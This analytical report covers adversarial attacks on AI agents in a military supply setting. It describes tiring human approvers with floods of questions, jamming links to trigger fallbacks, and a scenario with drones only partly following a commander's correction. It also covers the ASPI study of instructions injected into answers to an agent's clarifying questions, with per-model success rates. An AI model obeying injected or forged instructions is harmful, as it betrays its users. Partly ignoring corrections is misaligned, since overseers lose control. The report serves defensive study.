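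*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews in which 400 volunteers and professionals on public software projects judged code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 per cent. The median time before a review arrived rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues and shorter inspections. Overloaded officers are likely to show the same combination of slower answers and less scrutiny. Some of the extra approvals may have been deserved because the agents' code improved over time, though the number of lines per submission stayed flat and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

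Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people much more careful. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73 per cent of developers knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, but they were no more careful than the rest when an agent asked for approval. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

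Some people stop answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not have judged it.

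### What carries over to a military staff

The queue arithmetic applies to anyone who answers questions at a limited rate, including military staff. How much carelessness a flood would cause in a headquarters is unknown, because nobody has published a comparable experiment with military staff who answer agents. Officers train for pressure and may see the consequences of a wrong answer within the hour, but they also lose sleep and work under fire. Hospitals are perhaps a fairer comparison than software companies, since nurses work shifts with lives at stake. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of hospital warning systems, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 computer alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. Because the study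 relied partly on the nurses' own reports, it can't establish that the alerts were the cause.

Officers can come to answer clarification questions by habit, even though a question like "North crossing or south crossing?" has no default answer, unlike a permission request, which invites a yes. If 95 answers in 100 turn out to be "north", the officer will learn to say "north". An agent that displays the interpretation it ranks as most likely beside the question makes this habit easier to form.

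In Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that the coding agent presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans are more debatable than single commands, which explains part of the difference, but people may also pay more attention to rare, important questions. That is an argument for asking officers fewer questions and reserving them for important decisions.

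An enemy can deliberately tire the people who answer an agent's questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers into approving. An enemy could flood an officer with needless questions for a day so that the officer is less likely to examine the one that matters. The staff might not notice, because agents can begin acting faster than people can review them long before anything visibly fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this state oversight saturation.

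### Merging, quotas and reserved capacity

Merging identical questions gives the largest gain for the least effort. Suppose 30 questions arrive at once on top of the usual 15 an hour, and the officer can answer only 5 extra questions an hour. The backlog then takes six hours on average to clear. If 26 of the 30 questions ask about the same order and depend on the same report, software can combine them into one. That leaves 5 questions, which take about an hour to clear.

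The combined answer then moves 26 convoys, so a mistake does 26 times the damage. The software should show the officer how many agents are waiting for the answer, and the officer should spend longer on it, since combining the questions saves more than enough time. The software must compare the orders and the choices, not only the wording, or it may combine two questions about "the crossing" that refer to different rivers. An enemy can also keep the questions from matching by varying the false reports.

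A quota limits how many questions from one source reach the officer in an hour. Limiting each agent does little here, because thirty agents that each ask once are all within any sensible limit. It works better to limit each scout, sensor or radio, using software to identify whose report caused each question. If each may cause only two questions an hour, one compromised radio can't add the four that would raise the mean wait for an answer to an hour. A scout who has just watched the bridge collapse will also cause more questions than the quota allows, so the surplus should go to a second queue, with a warning to the officer, rather than be discarded.

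Reserved capacity keeps part of the staff free for certain questions. Suppose a second officer joins the first, and 19 questions arrive an hour, 3 of them urgent. If both officers work from one shared queue, the mean time to an answer is about 3.9 minutes for everyone. If one officer handles only urgent questions, those take 3.5 minutes on average, but the other 16 take 15. On an ordinary day, then, reserving an officer speeds up urgent answers only slightly and makes most agents wait about four times as long. But if a flood raises routine questions to 60 an hour, a shared queue grows without limit, while a reserved officer still answers urgent questions in 3.5 minutes on average.

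### Urgent questions first

Most headquarters can't spare a second officer, but the one they have can answer urgent questions first. Armies already sort messages this way. The United States and four of its closest allies give each message one of four levels of precedence, from Routine up to Flash, and aim to handle a Flash message within ten minutes.

Return to the single officer with 19 questions an hour, of which 3 are urgent. The officer finishes the answer in hand before turning to an urgent question. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, gives the mean wait before the officer takes up an urgent question as

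W₁ = R/(1 − ρ₁).

R is the mean time left on the officer's current answer when a question arrives. The officer is busy 95 per cent of the time, and under the simple model an answer in progress takes three more minutes on average, however long it has already taken. R is therefore 0.95 × 3, or 2.85 minutes. ρ₁ is the share of the officer's time that urgent questions take, 3/20 or 0.15. Dividing R by 1 − ρ₁ accounts for the other urgent questions already waiting. An urgent question therefore waits about 3.4 minutes on average, compared with 57 minutes in a single queue.

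As a result, the mean wait for the other 16 questions rises from 57 minutes to 67, while the average over all 19 stays at 57. Virtamo proves that changing the order of service only moves the waiting from one group to another. The change is still worthwhile because it greatly shortens the wait for a few questions while adding only a little to each of the others.

Giving urgent questions priority also works well against a flood of routine ones. Once routine questions keep the officer always busy, R is 3 minutes and an urgent question waits about 3.5 minutes, however many more the enemy provokes. So the enemy's best response is to make the false cases look urgent. The next table starts with 15 genuine questions an hour, 3 of them urgent, and adds false ones.

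| False questions added per hour | Mean wait, urgent questions | Mean wait, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 4, marked routine | 3.4 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 4, marked urgent | 4.4 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 8, marked urgent | 6.7 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 15, marked urgent | 30 minutes | Grows without limit |
| 17 or more, marked urgent | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

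Eight false emergencies an hour delay the real ones by only about four minutes, but they leave the officer time to answer 9 of the 12 genuine routine questions that arrive each hour. The routine backlog therefore grows by about three questions an hour, and an officer who looks only at the urgent queue would see little sign of it.

### Prioritisation as a game

Computer scientists have studied a related contest, where an attacker adapts to the order in which a defender investigates alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) modeled it for database auditors with a limited budget. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) extended the model to a game played over many rounds.

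Each round begins with false alerts from ordinary users. The attacker sees them, knows the defender's policy, and launches as many attacks as a budget allows, which raise more alerts. The defender sees how many alerts of each type are waiting, but not which ones come from attacks, and has time to investigate only some. An attack succeeds if the defender investigates none of its alerts, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

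Any fixed order fails against such an attacker, who picks attacks whose alerts come last. Choosing partly at random avoids this. Suppose the officer has time to check only one of two answers thoroughly. A successful deception about ammunition would do 100 units of damage, and one about spare tyres would do 50. If the officer always checks the ammunition answer, the enemy tampers with the tyre answer and the army loses 50. If the officer chooses at random, checking the ammunition answer two times in three and the tyre answer otherwise, the expected loss is about 33 whichever the enemy attacks. This works even if the enemy knows the odds, because it cannot predict which answer the officer will check next.

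Tong and colleagues compute such odds for much larger problems by having two learning programs repeatedly search for the best response to each other. In tests on fraud and intrusion detection, their policy lost less to this attacker than the alternatives did. In nearly all cases, this remained true when some of their assumptions about the attacker were wrong.

A headquarters can apply the principle by thoroughly checking a small random sample of routine answers. But the game doesn't fully model a flood. In the game, false alerts come from ordinary users at a known rate, and the attacker wants to avoid attention. An enemy who floods a headquarters creates the false cases and wants the officer to spend time on them, so random checks alone are not enough.

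The better protection is to keep the enemy from setting the priority. If an agent judges urgency from the reports it reads, a forged report that the bridge is about to fall both creates a question and moves it to the front of the queue. More sophisticated ranking doesn't remove this problem. Uetz and colleagues measured the chance that different ranking methods place a true alert above a false one. Ranking by the severity label on each detection rule scored 0.72 on average, and combining the label with patterns such as sudden clusters of alerts on one machine scored 0.92. But they used recorded attacks, in which the attackers could not adapt to the ranking, and an enemy who learns that clusters raise an alert's priority can produce clusters.

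A question's urgency should instead depend on facts that headquarters fixed before the doubtful information arrived, such as the precedence the commander gave the original order or the time of the convoy's slot on the bridge. Real emergencies can arise later, so units also need a way to mark questions as urgent, which headquarters can ration. If all units together may mark at most 6 questions an hour as urgent, those questions wait only about 4 minutes on average, however many routine ones the enemy provokes. Each unit should have its own share of the 6, so that an enemy who deceives one unit's supply agent can use up only that unit's share.

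## What an agent does when jamming prevents an answer

Overloading the logistics officer delays an answer, but jamming the radio link can prevent one altogether, because the supply agent's question may never reach headquarters or the officer's reply may never reach the trucks. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the agent does without an answer, and an enemy who knows or guesses what they chose can jam the link to make the agent do it.

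### What an agent can learn from silence

An agent can estimate how long a slow answer will take. In the simple queue model, if the mean time to an answer is 12 minutes, the chance that a question is still unanswered after t minutes is e^(−t/12). A jammed link has no such average, because the wait lasts until the enemy stops jamming or someone finds another way to get a message through.

A long silence does make a dead link more likely. Suppose one question in ten meets a dead link. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a dead link after t minutes of silence as

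0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9e^(−t/12)).

After 36 minutes without an answer, the probability of jamming rises from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. But if a flood of questions has raised the mean time to an answer to 60 minutes, the same silence raises the probability to only 17 per cent. An agent that doesn't know how busy headquarters is can conclude very little from silence, so an enemy who floods the officer with questions also makes jamming harder to notice.

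The commander may also be dead, or the headquarters may have switched off its radios while it moves. Each cause calls for a different response. If the officer is busy, the agent should wait. If the enemy is jamming one valley, the trucks could drive out of it. If the commander is dead, the agent needs to find whoever has taken over. An automatic receipt from headquarters would show that the question got through, but the officer might still be busy, or might have replied after the jamming began.

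Silence also gives the agent no evidence about what the order meant. When jammed, the agent would hear nothing whether the order meant north or south, so if p was 0.85 when it asked, p is still 0.85 an hour later. If designers let an agent treat silence as approval, the enemy can trigger that approval by jamming.

### Four fallbacks and how an enemy can trigger them

The simplest fallback is to wait. The trucks stay where they are until the link returns, so the enemy can hold them there by continuing to jam it. This helps the enemy most if its artillery can already reach the road.

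Returning to the depot takes the trucks out of danger, but the convoy then has to repeat the journey, so ten minutes of jamming could delay the battalion by several hours.

An agent can also keep following its last order and choose the more likely meaning of any unclear words. Jamming then doesn't stop the agent, which removes much of the enemy's reason to jam. But jamming can still block a correction. If the commander learns that the north bridge is under fire and recalls the trucks, jamming can keep the message from reaching them.

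The most cautious way to keep moving is to take only reversible steps, such as refuelling or driving to where the roads to the two crossings divide. The enemy gains little by triggering this fallback, but few steps are completely reversible, since each one uses fuel and time and may reveal the convoy. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes scoring each action from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo, and making the agent stop for fresh authorisation when the total reaches a budget that the commander has set. A jammed agent can't get that authorisation, so the budget has to be large enough for the agent to reach somewhere safe.

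Designers should assume that the enemy knows the fallback, because the enemy can jam a few convoys and watch what they do. The enemy would also learn how long an agent waits before falling back, and so how long to keep jamming. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in civilian software that checks agents' actions. If a check times out, allowing the action lets unsafe ones through, and blocking it denies service to legitimate users.

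### A ceiling on the convoy's losses

A good fallback can limit what the enemy gains even if the enemy knows it. Suppose the link is dead and the agent must either proceed or halt. Halting costs 20, because the convoy misses its slot at the bridge and has to take the next one. Going to the wrong crossing still costs 100. Proceeding is better when

100(1 − p) < 20, which is the same as p > 0.80.

An agent that follows this rule and judges p correctly has an expected loss of 100(1 − p) or 20, whichever is smaller. Its expected loss therefore can't exceed 20, even if the enemy plants ambiguity and jams every question. An undisturbed agent with p at 0.95 already has an expected loss of 5, so the combined attack adds at most 15.

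A staging point, where the trucks can wait within easy reach of both crossings, lowers the agent's maximum expected loss. Moving there carries a loss of 8, for the detour and a shorter delay. The agent now proceeds only if p is above 0.92 and otherwise drives to the staging point, so its expected loss never exceeds 8.

| Probability that the leading reading is right | Expected loss from proceeding | Best choice without a staging point | Best choice with a staging point |
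|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | Proceed, 5 | Proceed, 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 | Proceed, 10 | Move to staging point, 8 |
| 0.85 | 15 | Proceed, 15 | Move to staging point, 8 |
| 0.70 | 30 | Halt, 20 | Move to staging point, 8 |
| 0.50 | 50 | Halt, 20 | Move to staging point, 8 |

A staging point is useful with a working link too, since the trucks can drive there while their question waits in the queue.

An enemy who knows the staging point can jam the link and aim artillery at the place where the trucks will gather. If a hit there adds a loss of 60, the expected loss rises from 8 to as much as 68. If the enemy can cover only one staging point, the agent could reduce the expected loss by choosing at random among several. But it would need six equally good points to bring the expected loss down to 18, just below the loss from halting somewhere safe.

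The ceiling of 20 also holds only if the convoy misses just one slot. If the jamming continues, each further halt adds another 20. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying without knowing how long the season will last. The standard solution is to keep halting only while the total loss from halting is no more than the expected loss from proceeding. At p = 0.70, proceeding has an expected loss of 30, so the agent halts once, losing 20. If the link is still down at the next slot, the agent proceeds, for a total expected loss of 50. Under this rule, the agent's expected loss is never more than twice what it would have been if the agent had known from the start how long the jamming would last.

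### When the wrong crossing looks certain

The ceiling fails if the enemy can make the agent confident in a wrong reading. Suppose the commander meant north, but forged reports have made the agent 97 per cent sure of south. The agent calculates an expected loss of 3 and releases the convoy, but the brigade loses 100. A staging point doesn't help, because the expected loss is too low for the agent to use it.

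Jamming makes this deception easier. When the link works and p is 0.95 for north, an enemy needs false evidence with a strength of more than 171 to make the agent send the trucks south without asking. Without a link, the agent proceeds at anything above 80 per cent, so a strength of just over 76 is enough. Besides reducing the harm that doubt does, a staging point makes false certainty harder to create, because it raises the agent's threshold to 92 per cent and the required strength to about 219.

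The enemy can also jam selectively. If it blocks the real scouts' radios and leaves open the channel carrying its forgeries, all the reports that arrive will agree. An agent that doesn't notice the missing reports may take this agreement as confirmation.

Smaller errors do limited damage. If the agent overestimates p by at most e, it proceeds only when the true probability is above 0.80 − e, so its expected loss stays below 20 + 100e. An overestimate of 0.10 raises that limit from 20 to 30, or from 8 to 18 with a staging point. But the confidence expressed in a language model's output is easy to shift, and designers have little reason to assume that e will be small when an enemy is trying to increase it.

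### What drones do when they lose their link

Much more public information exists about drones that lose contact with their operators than about language-model agents that do. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on a continuous link to a person. When jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. Designers can program a drone to circle or fly home instead, but one that navigates by satellite can't do either reliably if the enemy also jams the satellite signal.

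CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so each side gains a great deal by cutting the other's links to its drones. Designers have responded by moving work from the operator to the machine. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, and Russia has gone furthest with a drone called the V2U. CSIS is inconsistent about whether fully autonomous drones have been fielded. It says in one passage that nobody has fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

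Jamming is only one motive for this change. Autonomy would also reduce the number of people needed for a strike. A strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack.

The comparison with the supply agent is loose, because losing its link may cut a drone off from its pilot, while the supply agent loses only the answer to a question. Better software can keep a drone flying without a link, but it can't provide a decision the commander never sent.

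### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It has no specific rule for degraded or lost communications. The nearest provision requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. When jamming blocks that input, the weapon can only end the engagement. But the provision doesn't require a weapon that stays within its limits to stop just because it has lost its link.

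The directive treats jamming, degraded communications, spoofing and decoys as foreseeable causes of failure, and it requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also makes clear that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a more specific rule, which the 2023 text omits. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon with degraded or lost communications would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still covers only weapons intended to engage targets that an operator has selected. A weapon designed to pick its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023)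 explains that weapons with such a mode generally need approval from senior officials.

Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, also points out that the 2023 text makes some weapons more dependent on their links. Certain defensive weapons choose their own targets while a person supervises them. Under the old text, the department could deploy them without special approval only where people were present, and those people could switch off a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 text drops the requirement that people be present. A distant supervisor can stop the weapon only through a link, which an enemy can jam.

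None of these rules applies to the supply agent. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, systems that aren't weapons, and autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it probably wouldn't cover the cyber agents in the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme either. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and commands weapons, but that probably still wouldn't cover a program that only routes ammunition trucks.

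The directive may soon change. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was due in early September, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the secretary with concerns about any revision that would compress testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, he also asked in the letter whether the department has assessed efforts by adversaries to deliberately cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons. An enemy could cause such an incident by jamming a link to trigger a known fallback.

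### The case for halting and the case for continuing

A halted convoy can still cross later, but trucks that have driven into enemy fire can't be brought back. The commander may also have learned something since giving the order and sent a recall that the jammer is blocking. Jamming around the convoy suggests that the enemy is active there, which gives the agent more reason to doubt its reports just when it can't check them. With weapons, there is also a moral argument. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that never engaging targets may be the right policy for weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. Those who accept this would rather miss a legitimate target than let a machine attack without a person in control.

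The first argument for continuing is that one jammer could halt every agent that follows the same cautious rule. If thirty supply agents halt and the army loses 20 from each, the total loss is 600, six times the loss from one convoy at the wrong crossing. The US Army requires human subordinates who can't reach their commander to act within the commander's intent rather than halt. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks adds that people exercise judgment when they authorise force, before anyone deploys a weapon, and that even conventional weapons have no continuous human oversight after that. It also argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important because the US military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. CSIS argues that caution is not neutral, because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates.

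If p is 0.85 for all thirty convoys, proceeding has an expected loss of 15 each, or 450 in total, compared with 600 for not proceeding. But if they all rely on the same reading of the same order, there is a 15 per cent chance that all thirty go to the wrong crossing, at a loss of 3,000. A commander might reasonably accept an extra 150 in expected loss to avoid that risk.

The argument from the commander's earlier judgment is also weaker for an agent that has just asked a question, because it asked about something the order didn't seem to settle, and the commander's judgment may not cover that. If the enemy planted the doubt, the order was clear all along and the argument is no weaker, but the agent can't tell whether that happened. It can still carry out the parts of the order that aren't in doubt. The battalion needs the ammunition at the river under either reading, so driving to the staging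 point serves the commander's intent without guessing about the crossing.

Firing a weapon has no such halfway step, which strengthens the case for halting. Defence against incoming missiles is an exception, because a ship that holds its fire may be hit within seconds. This may be why the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review if they engage only equipment such as missiles and aircraft.

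### Graded limits on autonomy

Sahoo's framework, published in March 2026, replaces the choice between halting and continuing with five levels of autonomy. Software continuously calculates a control score from six measures, each between 0 and 1:

- how well the agent's interpretation of its instructions matches what the operator meant
- how much corrections change the agent's behaviour
- how closely the agent's beliefs match the operator's
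- how much of the budget for irreversible actions is left
- how recently the agent and the operator exchanged status
- what share of the agents in a group still respond and behave consistently

The control score equals the lowest of the six measures, so one low measure is enough to restrict the agents. Software outside the agent enforces the limits, so the agent's reasoning can't override them.

| Control score | Level | What the agents may do |
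|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | Continue the mission under routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Continue, with more frequent checks by the commander |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Take reversible actions only, and exchange status with the commander |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | Protect themselves; anything else needs explicit authorisation |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | Follow a predefined safe behaviour, with no autonomous actions |

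Sahoo illustrates the framework with eight surveillance drones that watch a contested river crossing. The mission starts with a score of 0.92. After 23 minutes, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. One acknowledges the correction but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. The score drops to 0.58, and the software restricts all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the beliefs of the drone that did not fully comply and flags the false data source. By minute 45, the score has risen to 0.86.

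Sahoo invented the scenario and chose its numbers, so they are not experimental results. In the scenario, the partly absorbed correction was not the only cause of the restriction. The measure for corrections fell only to 0.67, which would have left the drones at the elevated level. The 0.58 comes from the growing gap between what the drones believed and what the commander believed.

The scenario is invented, but it shows how an enemy might trigger the limits on purpose. One false data source misled three drones, and the framework restricted all eight. An enemy who wanted to move something across the river might consider that a success, even though the software worked as designed and the commander regained control within 22 minutes.

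Sahoo's equations also imply that jamming alone could trigger the limits, though the scenario doesn't include this. The measure for recent contact is 1 − s/m, where s is the time since the last status exchange and m is a maximum the designers choose. If m is 60 minutes, the score falls below 0.6 after 24 minutes of jamming, below 0.4 after 36 and below 0.2 after 48. The first restriction could come sooner, because any agent that misses a scheduled exchange may take only reversible actions until contact resumes, and the drones in the scenario exchange status every 15 minutes.

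Jamming also prevents the drones from recovering. At the restricted level, they have to exchange status with the commander, and at the minimal level they need authorisation for almost every action. Both require a link, so the drones drop to the safe state and stay there until the jamming ends. A commander could reduce the damage by authorising a few specific actions before the mission, such as a convoy's move to its staging point, and letting agents take them at any level without contact.

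## How forged answers mislead an agent that has asked a question

An enemy who can transmit on the link, and not just jam it, can forge the commander's answer instead of only blocking it. Suppose the supply agent asks "North crossing or south crossing?" and the enemy replies "south" in the logistics officer's name. The agent releases the trucks to the south crossing, and nothing about the exchange looks unusual.

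Planted ambiguity and jamming both make it easier to mislead an agent with a forged answer. A weak false report is enough to make the agent ask a question, and a one-word forged reply can then mislead it. Jamming can stop the officer's real reply from arriving and contradicting the forgery.

### Why the agent tends to believe the answer

A forged answer arrives when the agent is expecting a reply, so the agent has less reason to suspect it than it would an unexpected message. The agent can't simply discard the answer, because it needs the information to continue. The answer also comes through the channel the agent uses to reach its own side, so the model is likely to treat it as the user's words.

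An enemy can use that trust to send a false answer, such as "south" when the south crossing is the wrong one. Like a forged report, this answer contains no hidden instruction for a filter to find, and it is one of the two options the agent offered. The agent also can't check the answer against its own knowledge, because it didn't know enough to choose without asking.

An enemy can also attach an extra instruction to a true answer. The reply might correctly name the north crossing but also tell the agent to send the timetable of later convoys to an outside address. This is prompt injection, and it may be harder to discover afterwards than a false answer, because the trucks arrive where the commander wanted them.

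### The ASPI study

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents obey an extra instruction attached to a true answer, but did not test plain false answers. Most of the team work with Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data for them.

All 728 scenarios involve civilian office work: 407 with email, calendars and files, 97 with workplace messaging, 94 with travel and 130 with banking. Each pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. In one, the user wants to update next month's rent payment, and the attacker wants the agent to send details of the user's scheduled payments to another account.

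The tasks come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for prompt injection. The researchers removed from each task one detail that only the user could supply, most often a date, a time or a recipient, so that the agent had to ask. A language model played the user and supplied the detail. In the attacks on the answer, this reply also contained the attacker's instruction. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal.

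The table shows attack success rates as percentages. "Tool output" means material the agent fetches itself, such as an email or a file.

| Model | Complete task, attack in tool output | After asking, attack in tool output | Attack in the answer, returned by the question tool | Attack in the answer, sent as a user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 51.6 |
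| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1 | 3.7 | 24.3 | 82.8 |
| o3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 34.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2 | 7.4 | 35.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 14.5 | 42.2 | 55.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 63.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 78.2 |

In the study's main comparison, between the first and third columns of figures, attack success rose from 1.8 to 34.0 per cent for o3, from 2.2 to 35.7 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash, and from 11.1 to 63.1 per cent for Kimi K2.5.

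The first column covers all 728 scenarios, but the others cover only those where the model asked its question (54 to 81 per cent of the total, depending on the model). When both figures cover the same scenarios, Kimi K2.5's increase shrinks from 52 points to 46, while o3's stays at about 31. The ranking of the models barely changed on the 68 scenarios where all ten asked.

### Separating the question from the answer

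Two things change between the first and third columns. The agent is now in the middle of clarifying a task, and the attack arrives in an answer instead of a fetched document. To separate the two effects, Sehwag and colleagues added the condition in the second column, where the agent asks, receives a harmless answer, and then meets the attack in tool output. The total change is the sum of two differences:

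(second column − first column) + (third column − second column).

The first difference is the effect of being in a questioning state, and the second is the effect of the answer channel. On matched scenarios, o3's increase of 31.3 points combined a 1.2-point decrease from the state with a 32.5-point increase from the channel. For Gemini-3-Flash, the state added 5.0 points and the channel added 28.3. DeepSeek V3.2 became 16.1 points harder to attack through tool output once it had asked a question, but the answer channel more than offset this by adding 26.3 points.

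In all nine models that became more vulnerable, the channel accounts for most of the increase. The danger comes mainly from how agents treat the reply, since asking a question does not in itself make most of them much easier to attack.

To study why forged answers misled the agents, the researchers had a language model read and label the agents' transcripts. The model often judged that an agent had treated the attacker's instruction as part of the task or necessary for it. Asking a precise question gave little protection. Many agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's. In *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, Siegel (2026) warns that a test that measures only task completion would count such a run as a success.

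### Why Claude Opus 4.7 looks both safe and unsafe

The appendix to the ASPI paper shows that Claude Opus 4.7's resistance to attack depends on how the answer to its question arrives. Attacks succeeded 2.2 per cent of the time when the answer came back as output from the tool the agent had used to ask, about the same as in ordinary work, and 58.3 per cent of the time when it arrived as a user message. The paper itself is inconsistent, describing the model as robust in both settings in one passage and listing it among models that degrade when they seek clarification in another. Siegel calls Opus 4.7 the only model that stayed robust in both settings, but that is true only when the answer comes through the tool.

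The higher figure is hard to interpret because an agent is supposed to do what its user says, so obeying a user message is not always a fault. Opus 4.7 carried out the attacker's goal even more often, 75.7 per cent of the time, when the researchers added that goal to the user's original request. The scoring also differs. According to Scale AI's *ASPI Benchmark*, the page that documents the study's code, an attack through a user message counts as successful if any of three wordings works. A single wording would succeed no more often than the three together.

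For an army, the difference between 2.2 and 58.3 per cent means that the software around the model can matter as much as the choice of model. If that software presents everything received over the radio link as the commander's own words, a forged reply reaches the model with the commander's authority.

### What two defences achieved

Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the two Gemini models. A prompt guard scans incoming messages and replaces suspicious passages with a short marker. Before the agent acts on the answer, a tool filter removes tools the task doesn't seem to need. The table shows how each defence affected attacks through the question tool, and how often agents still completed their tasks when the answer was harmless.

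| Model | Measure (per cent) | No defence | Prompt guard | Tool filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Attacks that succeeded | 35.7 | 27.0 | 23.9 |
| | Tasks completed, harmless answer | 55.2 | 24.7 | 49.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Attacks that succeeded | 24.3 | 12.3 | 19.3 |
| | Tasks completed, harmless answer | 78.7 | 43.0 | 68.8 |

The prompt guard halved the number of successful attacks against Gemini-3.1-Pro, but it also cut the share of completed tasks by almost half. The useful detail and the harmful instruction arrive in the same message, so a filter can easily remove too much or too little. The tool filter reduces task completion less, but it has to leave the agent every tool the task needs. Neither defence would stop a forged answer of "south", which would make the supply agent send the trucks to the wrong place with the same tool it needs to release the convoy.

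### How far the results reach

Each ASPI task lacks one detail, and the agent asks one question. Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to give an attacker more openings. They also used prepared attacks that did not adapt to the agent's behaviour, which can make agents look safer than they are. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most published success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks. VentureBeat reports that a single ordinary prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in software with a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

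In another respect, ASPI favours the attacker, because it assumes that the attacker can already put text into the answer. It measures only what the agent does next. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that an attacker in an office could do this through, for example, a shared chat channel where anyone can reply. None of the tasks is military, and a military link with working authentication would be harder to enter than an open chat channel.

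Newer models do well against ordinary prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures, which show that indirect attacks on three versions of GPT-5.6 succeeded between 2.9 and 3.8 per cent of the time. In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But these tests don't cover answers to an agent's own questions, and nobody appears to have published ASPI results for either model. Good results on the ordinary tests are not enough, because in ASPI, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in tool output but obeyed 12 per cent of those in answers.

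### When asking stops being worthwhile

The rule for asking assumed that every answer is genuine. To drop that assumption, let f be the probability that the enemy forges the answer and the agent follows it. Suppose the forgery causes the same loss L as a wrong guess. The expected cost of asking is then d + fL, so the agent should ask only when

(1 − p)L > d + fL, which is the same as p < 1 − d/L − f.

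With p at 0.85, L at 100 and d at 10, acting at once has an expected loss of 15, and asking has an expected loss of 10 + 100f. Asking is therefore better only if f is below 0.05, which means the enemy must get the agent to accept a false answer less than one time in twenty.

Hossain and colleagues obtained a rule of the same form for random errors, but an enemy can choose which answers to forge. It can leave a thousand routine answers alone and forge the one that determines where the brigade's last ammunition goes. For that question f would be close to 1, even though the average rate of forgery would be tiny. Designers therefore need to estimate f for the most valuable questions, where the enemy has the strongest reason to interfere.

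As the stakes L grow, d/L shrinks towards zero and delay matters less and less to the decision. The agent should then ask only if its own reading is more likely to be wrong than the answer is to be a successful forgery. Under this rule, a very uncertain agent would still ask even if forgeries were frequent, because its own reading is little better than a coin toss.

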